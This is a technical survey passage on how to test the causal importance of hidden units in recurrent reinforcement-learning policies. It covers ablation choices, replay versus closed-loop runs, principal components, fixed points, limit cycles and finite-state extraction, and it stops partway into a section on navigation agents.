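Suppose a controller moves a position p toward zero by adding a push u at each step, so that p(t+1) = p(t) + u(t). Two hidden units each equal p, and the push is −0.4 times their sum. The intact controller pushes by −0.8p, which reduces the distance to the target to a fifth of its previous value at each step. With one unit fixed at zero, the controller pushes by only −0.4p, and three fifths of the distance remains after each step.

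| Step | Position, intact | Push, intact | Position, one unit removed | Push, one unit removed | Push, one unit removed, in replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.8 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.032 | 0.36 | −0.144 | −0.016 |

In replay, the damaged controller's push is half the intact controller's at every step. In closed loop, only the first push is halved. The second push is larger than the intact controller's second push, because the weak first push left more distance to cover. After ten steps the damaged system is about 0.006 from the target, so a researcher who counts any final position within 0.01 as a success would conclude that the unit doesn't matter.

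The average push would not reveal the damage either, because over a long run the pushes add up to −1 in both systems as each moves from 1 to 0. Speed and total squared distance from the target do reveal it. The intact system comes within 0.01 of the target in three steps, while the damaged one takes ten. The squared distances sum to 1.04 for the intact system and 1.56 for the damaged one.

Comparing only the first action can also make an important unit look unimportant. Ger and Barak used a task in which the policy must bring a mass to rest at zero. Suppose the push is −0.1 times the position minus 0.5 times the velocity, and one hidden unit supplies the velocity. If the mass starts at rest at position 1, removing that unit doesn't change the first push. After three steps, the mass is even slightly closer to the target without the unit, at 0.70 instead of 0.75. But without the unit, the mass's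 swings grow by about 5% per step, or roughly elevenfold over 50 steps, while with it they shrink by about 23% per step.

These growth rates come from the eigenvalues of the combined system, which are the factors by which its natural motions grow or shrink at each step. Ger and Barak calculate the eigenvalues from a matrix that contains both the network's weights and the environment's equations. One could not tell from the weights alone that losing the velocity unit makes the policy fail.

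Replay is better for measuring what a unit adds to the policy's computation because both runs receive identical inputs, which is why Hawes and Nolan's displacement score relies on it. To test whether the task depends on the unit, closed-loop runs are better.

Another weakness of replay is that the policy may enter states it could never maintain while acting. Li and colleagues started a policy from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly replayed one episode's observations. Most of the stable activity patterns that emerged were "ghost orbits", whose actions would not have led to the replayed observations, so Li and colleagues discarded them. When an ablation changes an action, the same mismatch arises from the next step onwards, so the rest of the replay measures the unit's effect under inputs that the damaged policy might never receive.

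### Comparing intact and damaged agents

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, compared whole runs of intact and damaged controllers to find where the damage took effect. Their non-recurrent network had two layers, of 400 and 300 units, and chose each action from the current observation alone. They trained it separately to swing up a pendulum, to balance a pole on a cart, and to swing up a pole on a cart and then balance it. They then held blocks of neighbouring units at zero, from 5% to 90% of a layer at a time.

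To follow a run, each layer's activity was compressed into two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar activity patterns close together. In the task that combined swinging and balancing, the intact network's activity moved along one path during the swing-up, jumped to another as the pole steadied, and then switched back and forth between two paths as the cart moved left and right. One damaged network's activity differed slightly from the intact network's at the start and departed from it completely while the pole was steadying, after which the pole fell. Another network swung the pole up and held it briefly before dropping it. The pole then spun until the end of the run, and the activity traced a ring.

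These comparisons show the stage at which control fails, which a total score would not reveal. They are weaker evidence about why it fails. The zeroed units are part of the layer being plotted, so some of the initial gap may come directly from zeroing them. UMAP also distorts distances, and the same intact run looked slightly different in each plot. If the two runs begin from different physical states, an early gap may also reflect that difference.

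Fixing 30% of the first layer at zero left pole-balancing intact, and some ablations raised the score in the two swing-up tasks. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the network had spare or duplicated units. The position example suggests another explanation, which is that feedback compensated for the damage. Replaying the intact run's observations to the damaged network would help separate the two. If its actions barely differ from those in the intact run, other units are probably carrying the missing signal. If they differ a lot, but the damaged network still keeps the pole up when it runs on its own observations, feedback is compensating.

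### Reading memory from foraging paths

Long, varied behaviour is hard to compare step by step, so some researchers first describe what an agent does and then look for matching information in its hidden state. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on a 512-unit GRU agent that had to survive in a simulated world of 96 by 96 squares. The agent saw only a 9-by-11 window around itself, and it had to avoid predators and find water and food patches that ran out. Whenever it died, it started again in a new arena.

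The agents first made widening loops out from the starting point and later travelled directly between food patches they had already found. To learn how the agents chose patches, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the situation 50 steps before each meal. The agents tended to pick patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more food, and to avoid patches where they had met predators. Agents without recurrence often got stuck in small loops and died sooner, so the task requires memory.

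Linear probes could recover the agent's position, relative to its starting point, 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as implicit planning. But position changes gradually, so a hidden state that held only the current location and a usual direction of travel could probably predict some of the future path. In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) acknowledge that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent plans a route to food or decides at each moment where to go.

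The probes' success also depended on training the agents to predict their own position as well as seek reward. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the prediction requirement, the probes' accuracy fell to chance, but the agents' movements looked much the same, and their performance dropped only in large arenas. Agents evidently can forage competently in a small arena without a position signal that a linear probe can read.

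Removing recurrence or a training objective changes the whole agent, so neither experiment identifies units that guide the choice of patch. A researcher could test the planning claim more directly with a paired run, overwriting only the part of the hidden state that predicts the future position and checking whether the agent heads somewhere else.

### Turning a policy into a finite-state machine

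A finite-state machine summarises many rollouts in one diagram. It has a limited number of memory states and moves between them depending on the observation. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) introduced a way to convert a trained recurrent policy into such a machine. The method inserts small networks that round the hidden state and the observation features to a few discrete values, then records which state follows which. A standard algorithm can shrink the machine to the fewest states that give the same actions.

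Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that shrinking the machine this way merged situations that people would consider quite different. They instead kept the full machine and collapsed only the stretches in which one state always led to the next. The remaining states were decision points, where the observation determines what happens next. In one machine for the game Bowling, only 5 of 630 states were decision points.

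In Pong, the reduced diagram had a single decision point, which the policy reached once per round. Danesh and colleagues compared two game frames that led to different branches and calculated which pixels accounted for the difference. The ball and the tips of the paddles stood out. The branches reflected the ball's slightly different starting position in odd and even rounds, although the highlighted pixels look like evidence of sensible play.

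They then tested whether the choice mattered by removing a branch, forcing the machine to take the most common branch instead, and playing again. If the score did not drop, they removed the branch permanently. In all seven Atari games, this eliminated every decision point without lowering the score. One Space Invaders machine went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820. The pruned machines played fixed sequences of moves regardless of what was on the screen.

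The policies responded to observations, as the original branches show, but they could have scored well without doing so. These games were deterministic, so the same moves always produced the same result. Observations mattered more where conditions varied. The pole-balancing machines kept 2 decision points, and one machine for landing a spacecraft kept 184 of 195. In randomized versions of the Atari games, different episodes passed through largely separate sets of states, and the diagrams were hard to interpret.

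Researchers can use decision points to choose when to intervene. Changing a unit just before a decision point that survives pruning is more likely to affect the outcome than changing it during a fixed sequence of moves. However, a decision point does not correspond to any particular unit, because the rounding acts on the whole hidden state.

More recent extraction methods produce much smaller machines. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained recurrent policies on planning problems with up to 520,000 states and fitted small controllers to the observations and actions in their rollouts. In an evasion task with 314,000 states, the recurrent policy succeeded 85% of the time, and a controller with three memory states succeeded 84% of the time. An algorithm can calculate such a controller's exact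 performance, which is generally impractical for the original network.

Three states were not enough when one policy had to handle thousands of variants of an obstacle-avoidance task. The gap between the policy and its extracted controller widened as the policy improved. A copy with continuous memory matched the original policy, so the limit on memory caused the gap. Because Hudák and colleagues treat the policy as a black box, their controllers indicate how much memory a behaviour needs but not which hidden units supply it.

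## What does the geometry of hidden states add?

A policy's hidden state is a point in a space with one axis per unit, and it traces a path during a rollout. Researchers can often learn more about a policy from the shape of this path than from a list of units. In a walking robot, for example, the path may be a loop that closes once per stride. Geometric methods describe such paths with a few directions, each a weighted combination of units. To find important units, a researcher has to work back from the directions to the units, and the usual ways of doing this can mislead.

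### Principal components and loadings

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which hidden activity varies most. The researcher subtracts each unit's mean, computes the covariance of every pair of units, and finds the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix C:

C vₖ = λₖ vₖ

zₖ(t) = vₖᵀ(h(t) − mean of h)

The k-th principal component is the vector vₖ, scaled to length 1. The activity's position along it at time t is zₖ(t), and λₖ is the variance of that position. Dividing λₖ by the sum of all the λs gives the component's share of the total variance. The i-th entry of vₖ is unit i's loading, and researchers usually use these loadings to relate a component to individual units.

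In Hawes and Nolan's track-running network, the path in the first two components formed a loop that corresponded to positions along the track. Those two components were enough to decode the agent's location. But most components drew on many units, and most units contributed to several components, so the loadings did not narrow the network down to a few important units.

Loadings also depend on how the units are scaled, which can be unrelated to the policy's computation. A unit whose activation varies widely gets a large loading even if its outgoing weights are tiny, and rescaling every unit to the same variance changes the components. When components have equal variance, their loadings are not uniquely determined. For example, if two units follow h₁ = cos θ and h₂ = sin θ around a full circle, every direction in their plane has the same variance, so unit 1's loading in the first component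 could be anything from −1 to 1. Hidden-state paths that form loops often come close to this case.

A researcher can avoid the problem by adding up a unit's squared loadings over all K components of interest:

pᵢ = v₁ᵢ² + … + v_Kᵢ²

This score measures how much of a unit's axis lies within the chosen subspace, the set of all linear combinations of the K directions. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating these directions within the subspace doesn't change it. On the circle, both units score 1. The score doesn't measure whether the subspace affects the action.

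### Why large variance need not mean large influence

With a linear readout a = wᵀh, component k contributes (wᵀvₖ)² λₖ to the variance of the action. A component perpendicular to the readout weights w contributes nothing, however large its own variance λₖ is.

A principal component can explain most of the variance in hidden states without affecting the current action. Suppose a policy has two hidden units, h₁ = s + u and h₂ = s − u, where s and u are uncorrelated signals with standard deviations of 3 and 0.3, and its action is h₁ − h₂ = 2u. The first principal component is proportional to the sum of the units and explains 99% of the variance, but it has no effect on the current action. The action depends entirely on the second component, which is proportional to their difference and explains the remaining 1%.

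Both units have loadings of about 0.71 in magnitude on both components, so the loadings can't be used to tell a unit that matters from one that doesn't. Ablating a unit doesn't isolate either component. Setting h₁ to zero changes the action to u − s and raises its standard deviation from 0.6 to about 3. Before the ablation, s had no effect on the action only because the two units' contributions of s cancelled, and removing either unit leaves the other's contribution in the action.

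Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, found that training can produce networks of both kinds for the same task. In an aligned network, the readout weights point along the largest components. In an oblique network, they are nearly perpendicular to them. The size of the readout weights largely decides which kind emerges, because

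output = ρ × |w| × |h|

where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the hidden state. The task fixes the size of the output, and a stable recurrent network can't make its activity arbitrarily small. Large readout weights therefore require a small ρ.

One task was to produce a clockwise or anticlockwise rotation on cue. The two largest principal components reconstructed the output almost perfectly when the readout weights were small (R² = 0.99), but captured almost none of it when the weights were large (R² = 0.005). With large weights, a good fit required eight components, even though five explained 90% of the variance. In the two leading components of this large-weight, or oblique, network, activity rotated the same way for both cues, so anyone who plotted only those components would have missed the difference between the two behaviours.

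According to Schuessler and colleagues, standard software starts networks with large readout weights, which favours oblique dynamics. They trained their networks to reproduce target outputs rather than act in an environment, so control policies may behave differently. If a policy's readout is linear, a researcher can check it by computing wᵀvₖ for each component.

Components of the hidden state that the readout ignores can still affect later outputs. Schuessler and colleagues pushed the hidden state once, either along the readout weights or along a large component, and then let the network run. In the oblique network, the push along the readout weights caused a large immediate error, but the output soon returned to normal. An equal push along the largest component permanently shifted the timing of the rotation. Large components affect future outputs because they take part in the recurrent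 feedback loops that sustain the network's activity.

Directions with low variance can still be important. Large readout weights would have amplified any noise along the readout direction, so the oblique networks learned to suppress it until activity fluctuated less along that direction than along a random one. In Hawes and Nolan's network, clamping a component with only 4.1% of the variance cut performance on trials without a cue by 93%.

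### Operative dimensions

The same mismatch between size and influence appears in the recurrent weights. Krause, Cook and colleagues, in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, trained 100-unit networks either to add up whichever of two noisy inputs a context signal selected or to generate sine waves. They split each weight matrix into 100 patterns and rebuilt the network from the strongest ones. In their example networks, keeping the error within four times that of the full network took 88 patterns for the context task and 86 for the sine waves.

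Adding patterns also changed performance abruptly. A context network rebuilt from 60 patterns handled both choices correctly, but adding the 61st sent activity to the wrong endpoint on half of the trials in one context. The extra pattern changed the dynamics only slightly, near the point where the two choices separate.

Krause and colleagues therefore looked for directions whose removal most changes the network's next step. Removing a direction a of length 1 from the weight matrix W gives

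Ŵ = W − a(aᵀW)

Removing a direction a from the output of the recurrent weight matrix W shifts the next hidden state by an amount proportional to |aᵀWr|, where r is the vector of the units' outputs. The operative dimensions combine the directions with the largest effect at more than 100 points along the network's usual paths into a single ordered set. Only 15 were needed for the context task and 29 for the sine waves.

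The formula implies that the most influential direction at any point is Wr, the input the units receive from each other at that moment. Operative dimensions are therefore the main directions of the signals that the recurrent weights carry during the task. Ordering patterns by strength ignores those signals, so it can rank a pattern highly even if the task never uses it. Hawes and Nolan also ordered patterns by strength, so their count of more than 224 may overstate how many directions their network needs, although their standard of 99% reward was stricter.

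Tracing the computation back to individual units is no easier here. Krause and colleagues computed separate operative dimensions for each context. A network rebuilt from one context's dimensions performed poorly in the other, so the two contexts relied on different parts of the weight matrix. This organisation was not apparent in the contributions of individual units.

The method also depends on where in the hidden space the researcher samples. Points chosen at random gave much worse results than points on the network's usual paths. So a direction that a robot's policy uses only in rare emergencies could be missing from the results if the recorded rollouts contain no emergencies.

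### Fixed points and linearisation

Principal components describe where the hidden state goes, but not the forces that move it there. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed looking for fixed points, where the update leaves the hidden state unchanged. For a policy with a constant observation x, this means minimising

q(h) = ½ |f(h, x) − h|²

A fixed point has q = 0, while a slow point has a small but nonzero q, and the state there drifts so little that it may serve as a memory for the length of the task. Because q can have many minima, the researcher starts the search from many states recorded during normal operation.

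Near a fixed point, a small displacement δ changes at each step approximately as

δ(t+1) = J δ(t)

where J, the Jacobian, contains the derivative of every unit's next value with respect to every unit's present value. If an eigenvalue of J has a magnitude below 1, displacements along its eigenvector shrink; above 1, they grow. A fixed point at which every displacement shrinks is an attractor. One at which some shrink and others grow is a saddle.

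A single unit with the update h(t) = tanh(2h(t−1) + x) is a simple example. With x = 0, it has fixed points at about −0.96, 0 and 0.96. The derivative is 2 at the middle point and about 0.17 at the outer ones, so the unit moves away from zero and settles at one of the outer values, where it can store one bit. If x is held at 1, only one fixed point remains, at about 0.995, so the unit can no longer store the bit.

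Sussillo and Barak applied the method to a 1,000-unit network that stored three bits, each set by brief input pulses. Starting from 600 recorded states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and most of the others were saddles with one unstable direction. As they increased the strength of a pulse from zero, the activity passed closer to a saddle and eventually crossed over to the next memory. The geometry thus explains how the network switches between memories, which separate recordings of the units would not reveal.

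Eigenvectors provide a way back to the units, but each eigenvalue has two of them. The right eigenvector gives the pattern of activity that grows or shrinks, and the left eigenvector gives the effect of pushing each unit on that pattern. Suppose the linearised update is

h₁(t+1) = 0.9h₁(t) + h₂(t)

h₂(t+1) = 0.1h₂(t)

The slowly fading pattern, with eigenvalue 0.9, consists only of h₁, so its right eigenvector gives unit 2 a weight of zero. But the left eigenvector is proportional to (1, 1.25), so a push to unit 2 eventually has 1.25 times the effect of an equal push to unit 1. A researcher who looked only at the activity pattern would dismiss the more influential unit. Left eigenvectors are closer to a causal measure than loadings are, but they apply only to small changes near one fixed point with one constant observation.

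In *Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers*, Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024) tracked fixed points through training in 64-unit networks that learned to balance a pendulum. When the networks observed only the pendulum's angle, activity in the top two components came to form a ring, which suits a circular variable. A stable fixed point for the upright position appeared first, and an unstable one for the hanging position appeared later. The pendulum itself, without control, is unstable when upright and stable when hanging.

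Huang and colleagues found that reward rose as the stable fixed point approached its final position in five training runs, but this relationship may reflect only training time. Moving the fixed point while leaving the rest of the network unchanged would better test whether its position affects reward.

### Fixed points and neural pushes in a walking robot

In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) used these methods to compare a robust and a fragile controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in simulation. Each controller had an LSTM with 128 cells, and they analysed the 128 cell-state and 128 hidden-state values together. The controllers differed in how far back in time the training signal travelled, 16 steps for the robust one and 4 for the fragile one. After both had trained with random pushes, the robust controller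 reliably recovered from sideways forces of at least 3 times the robot's body weight, while the fragile one withstood 1.5 to 2.5 times, depending on the side.

With sensory input set to zero, the robust controller had three fixed points: two attractors with a saddle between them. The fragile controller had seven, including four saddles. When told to stand in place without sensory input, the robot with the fragile controller kept stepping, while the other stood still.

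Rush and colleagues link the extra saddles to the poorer balance, but they compared only one controller of each kind, and the two could differ in many other ways. The fixed points also assume constant sensory input, which a walking robot never receives. Even the zero input was not quite zero when it reached the LSTM, because earlier layers added constant terms. When they set the recurrent state to zero, the fragile controller kept walking, which suggests that it relied mainly on sensory input. Its fixed points may therefore explain little about how it walks.

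Pushing the hidden activity while the robot walks gives better evidence, because it is an intervention. A push to the robust controller's activity along the first principal component shifted the timing of the gait when it pointed in the direction the activity was already moving. The same push had almost no effect later in the stride, when it was perpendicular to that motion. A push along the fourth component had little effect even when it was partly aligned with the motion.

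A limit cycle would be expected to behave this way. A push along the loop moves the activity to an earlier or later stage of the stride, from which it can continue, whereas a push away from the loop dies out. A component's influence therefore depends on both the timing and the direction of the push, so testing a unit at only one stage of the stride could easily miss its effect. Rush and colleagues pushed all the units at once, in proportion to their loadings, so the results don't show which units had to move for the timing to shift.

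### Limit cycles in many recurrent policies

In 2026, Li and colleagues found similar loops in a much wider range of policies. They trained vanilla recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba models, using two very different methods. PPO adjusts the weights along an estimated gradient of the reward. Evolution strategies test many random changes to the weights and shift the weights towards the changes that score well. The tasks were navigation in 10-by-10 mazes, where the agent could see only the 3-by-3 area around itself, and video games from the Procgen collection, which generates new levels automatically.

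The agent played the same maze or level several times in a row. It returned to the start each time it reached the goal but kept its hidden state, so it could explore in early episodes and then use what it had learned. Once its behaviour had settled, the hidden state traced a closed loop in each episode. Flattening the hidden space to two dimensions can make an open path look closed, so Li and colleagues measured the gap between the start and end of each loop in the full space and found it was about 0.00001.

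A loop is a limit cycle only if the system returns to it after small disturbances. The trained policies have mostly negative Lyapunov indicators, which is evidence that the system does return.

Li and colleagues explain the loops with a short proof. Suppose that each update multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most c, where c is below 1, and that the observations repeat every T steps. One full period then multiplies the distance by at most cᵀ, so all the states converge on the same loop. With c = 0.95 and T = 50, less than 8% of the original distance remains after one period.

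The assumption can hold only in limited regions of the hidden space, because the replays that revealed ghost orbits settled into many different loops. As evidence of local shrinkage, Li and colleagues linearised a maze-trained GRU at all 50 steps of one loop and found only decaying eigenvalues. This is weaker than the proof requires, because a disturbance can grow temporarily even if every eigenvalue indicates decay, and because the calculation left out the observations. The Lyapunov measurements are more convincing, since they follow actual disturbances in the policy and its environment.

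Repeated episodes partly explain this because they supply repeating observations. Li and colleagues note that policies for continuous tasks without such resets may have fixed points or chaotic activity instead.

### Canonical correlation between hidden activity and behaviour

Li and colleagues also asked whether similar behaviours have similar loops. They used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two sets of measurements by finding a weighted combination of each that correlates as strongly as possible:

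ρ₁ = max over u and v of corr(Xu, Yv)

Each row of X describes the hidden activity in one sample, and the same row of Y describes the behaviour in that sample. After finding the best pair of weight vectors, u and v, the method repeatedly finds the next best pair whose combinations are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The result is a list of matched dimensions with a correlation for each.

Li and colleagues represented each path as an image, brightest along the path and fading with distance from it, and each loop of hidden activity by its average position. They reduced both with principal component analysis before matching them. With 20,000 samples per setting, the correlations stayed above 0.7 for all ten leading dimensions in mazes and Procgen games. Distances between paths also correlated with distances between loops, at 0.95 for Mamba in mazes, 0.85 for Mamba in Jumper and 0.75 for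 a GRU in Jumper.

As a control, they generated random hidden states that produced the same actions as the real ones. With these states, the correlations collapsed after three dimensions, so choosing the right actions does not by itself explain the match. But the random states contained no history of observations. An untrained recurrent network given the agent's real observations would be a harder test, since frozen random networks can also preserve much of the past. Some of the match might come from the observations themselves, because different paths pass different walls.

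Canonical correlation cannot identify important units by itself. The canonical correlations between the full hidden state and the behaviour stay the same under any invertible linear mixing of the units, because the weights in u change to compensate. Those weights are also unreliable when units are strongly correlated, for the same reason that regression can't separate two units with identical activity.

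### Injecting part of a hidden state

Correlations could be high even if the policy ignored the matched dimensions, so Li and colleagues tested them with an intervention, but only in the maze-trained GRU that had learned through evolution strategies. An agent that started a new maze with an empty memory typically took about 250 steps to settle on its best path. When they started an episode with a hidden state taken from an agent that had already settled, the typical time fell to about 50 steps.

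They then converted the injected state into its canonical dimensions and replaced some of these with random values before converting it back.

| Hidden state at the start | Typical steps to settle |
|---|---|
| Empty memory | 250 |
| Complete state from a settled agent | 50 |
| Behaviour-aligned dimensions kept, all others randomised | 50 |
| Behaviour-aligned dimensions randomised, all others kept | 250 |

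The behaviour-aligned subspace was therefore sufficient for the head start, given the rest of the network, and the other dimensions could not replace it. This is causal evidence that the policy uses route information stored in that subspace.

Random values can do damage by putting the network in a state it would never normally reach, regardless of what information they replace. That explanation is less likely here because randomising the other dimensions did no visible harm, and randomising the aligned ones returned the agent to its usual exploration time instead of slowing it further. But the aligned dimensions may account for more of the hidden state's variance than the others, which would make randomising them a larger disturbance. Comparing them with unaligned dimensions of equal variance would settle whether this explains the difference.

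The experiment tests only the effect of the starting memory on how soon the agent settles. It does not test whether the same subspace selects each move once the agent is under way, or whether the result holds for Mamba, PPO or the Procgen games.

A policy can also depend on a subspace without depending on any single unit. Suppose a policy stores a route signal as the sum of its 256 units, with an equal share in each. Randomising that direction would erase the signal, but removing a single unit would reduce it by only 1/256, or about 0.4%. In another policy, three units might carry the whole signal, and removing one of them could send the agent the wrong way. The score pᵢ would distinguish these cases if computed for the aligned subspace, because it would be small and equal for every unit in the first policy and close to zero for all but three in the second. Researchers would still have to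 test whether a high-scoring unit is causally important. Li and colleagues intervened on whole groups of directions, so their results are compatible with either arrangement.

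## How should a hidden unit be ablated?

A high correlation or loading makes a hidden unit a candidate for causal importance, and an ablation tests whether behaviour depends on it. The researcher has to choose what value replaces the unit's activation, which connections carry the replacement, and how long it lasts. The same unit can look vital or useless depending on these choices.

### The replacement value

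Suppose a robot's policy has a hidden unit that equals 0 on 90% of steps and 10 on the other 10%, so its mean is 1. The robot brakes whenever the unit exceeds 0.5. The table shows how often the robot makes the wrong choice if a researcher replaces the unit's value at every step, assuming the right moments to brake stay the same.

| Replacement | Steps on which the robot brakes | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
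| None | 10% | 0% |
| Zero | 0% | 10% |
| Mean | 100% | 90% |
| Value from a random recorded step | 10% | 18% |
| Best constant (anything up to 0.5) | 0% | 10% |

Without information from this unit, the robot could still be right 90% of the time by never braking. Fixing the unit at its mean makes the robot wrong far more often because the mean happens to trigger braking. If the unit instead rested at 10 and dropped to 0 to make the robot brake, with a threshold of 5, zeroing it would make 90% of choices wrong, and fixing it at its mean would make only 10% wrong.

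Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two sources of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information that the unit carried. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which either makes the network treat the situation as a different one or conflicts with the other units in a way that never occurred in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace a component with the constant a* that keeps the network's outputs closest to the intact network's:

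a* = the value of a that minimises E[loss(output with the component fixed at a, normal output)]

One test of this "optimal ablation" used the attention heads and layers of GPT-2-small, a language model, on a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as random replacement and 33.0% as much as fixing at the mean. Most of the damage from the older methods was therefore spoofing. These components are much larger than single hidden units, so the proportions may be different in a control policy. The constant that best preserves recorded actions may also not best preserve reward in closed loop.

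Zero is the easiest replacement value to apply, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that it is not inherently neutral for a network. Whether this matters depends partly on the unit's usual activation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from zeroing units with the damage from replacing them with their means in seven language models. In five of the models, whose units had means very close to zero, the two measures had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose unit means are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Mean replacement can also do more damage than zeroing, and it did significantly more in the image classifiers of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018).

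Fixing a unit at its mean tests whether the policy depends on the unit varying. For a walking robot, the average over a gait cycle is more specific, because it keeps the unit's usual level at that speed but removes its rhythm and any reaction to a stumble. Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) used this average in their quadruped ablations in *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*. When many units are fixed this way, the hidden state moves towards the centre of its limit cycle, which it never reaches in normal walking. For example, if two units follow cos θ and sin θ, their averages put the state at (0, 0), one radius from every point on the cycle.

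A researcher can avoid giving a unit an implausible value by resampling, or replacing its value with one recorded in another rollout. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this probably the most principled choice, since every replacement occurs naturally, but resampling requires averaging over many replacements. Resampling and mean replacement can give very different results. For example, if a unit is −1 or +1 with equal probability and the robot's speed is the unit's absolute value, resampling leaves the speed at 1, while fixing the unit at its mean of 0 stops the robot.

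Ablating a unit in a recurrent policy also requires choosing how its replacement values vary over time. Drawing a new value at every step turns a steady memory into noise, which can disrupt any unit that accumulates the ablated unit's signal. Copying a whole sequence from another rollout keeps the signal steady and makes only its content wrong.

Scaling a unit by a factor k shows how behaviour depends on the strength of its signal. The researcher has to decide whether to scale the unit's stored value or only its output. For example, a unit that keeps 90% of its value at each step retains 59% after five steps. Halving only its output gives the rest of the policy about 30% of the original signal at that point. Halving the stored value at every step leaves less than 2%, so this experiment mostly tests the loss of memory.

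### Route and duration

After choosing a replacement value, the researcher can send it along all of the unit's connections, only those to the readout, or only the recurrent ones, as Hawes and Nolan did.

Replacing a unit's activation for only part of an episode can show when the policy needs the unit. Suppose an agent sees a cue, waits 40 steps and then makes a choice. If the unit only passes the cue into memory, replacing its activation hurts performance only while the cue is visible. If the unit stores the cue, replacing its activation at any point in the delay hurts performance. If it only helps convert the memory into a choice, replacing its activation hurts performance only at the end. Replacing the activation for the whole episode would hurt performance in all three cases, so the experiment could not distinguish them.

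| Intervention | Causal question |
|---|---|
| Fix at zero | What happens when the unit sends no signal? |
| Fix at the overall mean | Does the policy need the unit to vary? |
| Fix at the gait-cycle average | Does walking need the unit's rhythm or its reactions? |
| Replace with values from other rollouts | Does the value have to fit the current situation? |
| Scale up or down | How does behaviour depend on the signal's strength? |
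| Replace on the readout route only | Does the unit affect the current action directly? |
| Replace on the recurrent route only | Does the unit affect actions through later hidden states? |
| Replace briefly | When does the policy need the unit? |
| Replace for the whole episode | Can the trained policy do the task without the unit? |

### Cell state and hidden state in an LSTM

An LSTM updates a unit's cell state c and hidden state h by

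c(t) = f × c(t−1) + i × g

h(t) = o × tanh(c(t))

Here g is the candidate update to the cell state, and f, i and o are the forget, input and output gates. In a standard LSTM, all four depend on the current input and the previous hidden state, so a unit's cell state can affect the other units and the readout only through that unit's hidden state, h.

In an LSTM, zeroing only a unit's hidden state h for one step leaves its stored value in the cell state c, whereas zeroing both erases that value. Zeroing c after the network has computed h changes only later actions, not the current one.

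Holding h at zero at every step of an episode silences the unit completely, whatever its cell state contains, so zeroing c too makes no further difference. Zeroing c(t−1) just before each update, while leaving h alone, is more informative because it tests whether the policy needs the unit's memory. The unit can then respond to the current input but can't accumulate anything.

### Lesioning and silencing time cells

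In *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lin, Huang and Richards (2023) made an early comparison of routes in agents trained with reward. They asked whether time cells, which peak at one moment of a delay, and "ramping cells", whose activity steadily rises or falls, help an agent keep time or remember.

They trained agents with 128 LSTM units on two tasks. In one, the agent saw two stimuli lasting 10 to 40 steps each and had to report which lasted longer. In the other, it saw a stimulus on the left or right, waited 40 steps and had to choose the opposite side. Both kinds of cell appeared in both tasks, although only the first requires timing. The criteria for a time cell were very loose, since almost every unit in an untrained network met them.

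The "lesioning" experiments set the cell and hidden states of chosen units to zero at every step, and the effects spread through the recurrent weights. The "silencing" experiments let the recurrent network run normally, copied its activity at each step, zeroed the chosen units in the copy and passed only the copy to the layers that choose the action. Silencing therefore removes the units' direct effect on those layers but leaves their effect on the recurrent network intact.

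They compared the effects of ablating time cells, ramping cells and units drawn at random from the whole network. They began with 5 units and added 5 at a time, up to 125. For each of 50 trained agents and each type of cell, they repeated the whole sequence with 50 random selections, so that a few unusually important units would not determine the result.

When Lin and colleagues lesioned units, performance fell by about the same amount whichever of the three cell types they chose, and it approached chance as they lesioned more units. Silencing also affected the three types about equally, but they had to silence many more units to reduce performance. They concluded that time and ramping cells contribute largely by sustaining the network's recurrent activity, and that the final choice depends on a signal spread over many units.

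The evidence that tuning to time is unimportant is weaker than it looks, because the groups overlapped. The random groups could contain time and ramping cells, and when there weren't enough cells of one type, Lin and colleagues filled the group with other units. Any two groups of 125 units out of 128 share at least 122, so the largest groups had to give similar results. Only the smaller groups are of much use for testing whether the types differ, and a stricter control would have drawn the random groups only from units that were neither time cells nor ramping cells.

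The gap between lesioning and silencing also has two possible explanations. Lesioning removes signals that the other units use, and it feeds zeros into the network at every step of the delay, which may push the other units into states they never normally reach. Silencing can't push them into such states because it leaves the recurrent activity normal. Repeating the lesions with resampled sequences would help show how much of the gap comes from the loss of useful signals.

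### Vector and transition units

Classifying units by their correlations predicted a much more specific deficit in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* (Lan, Hunt and Summerfield, 2025). The agents, each with 100 LSTM units, had to reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid of objects. Every trial used a new layout, and the agent had only a noisy memory of where the goal and a few landmarks were. It could move by choosing a direction, such as up or left, or by choosing an adjacent object, but some trials allowed only one of these methods.

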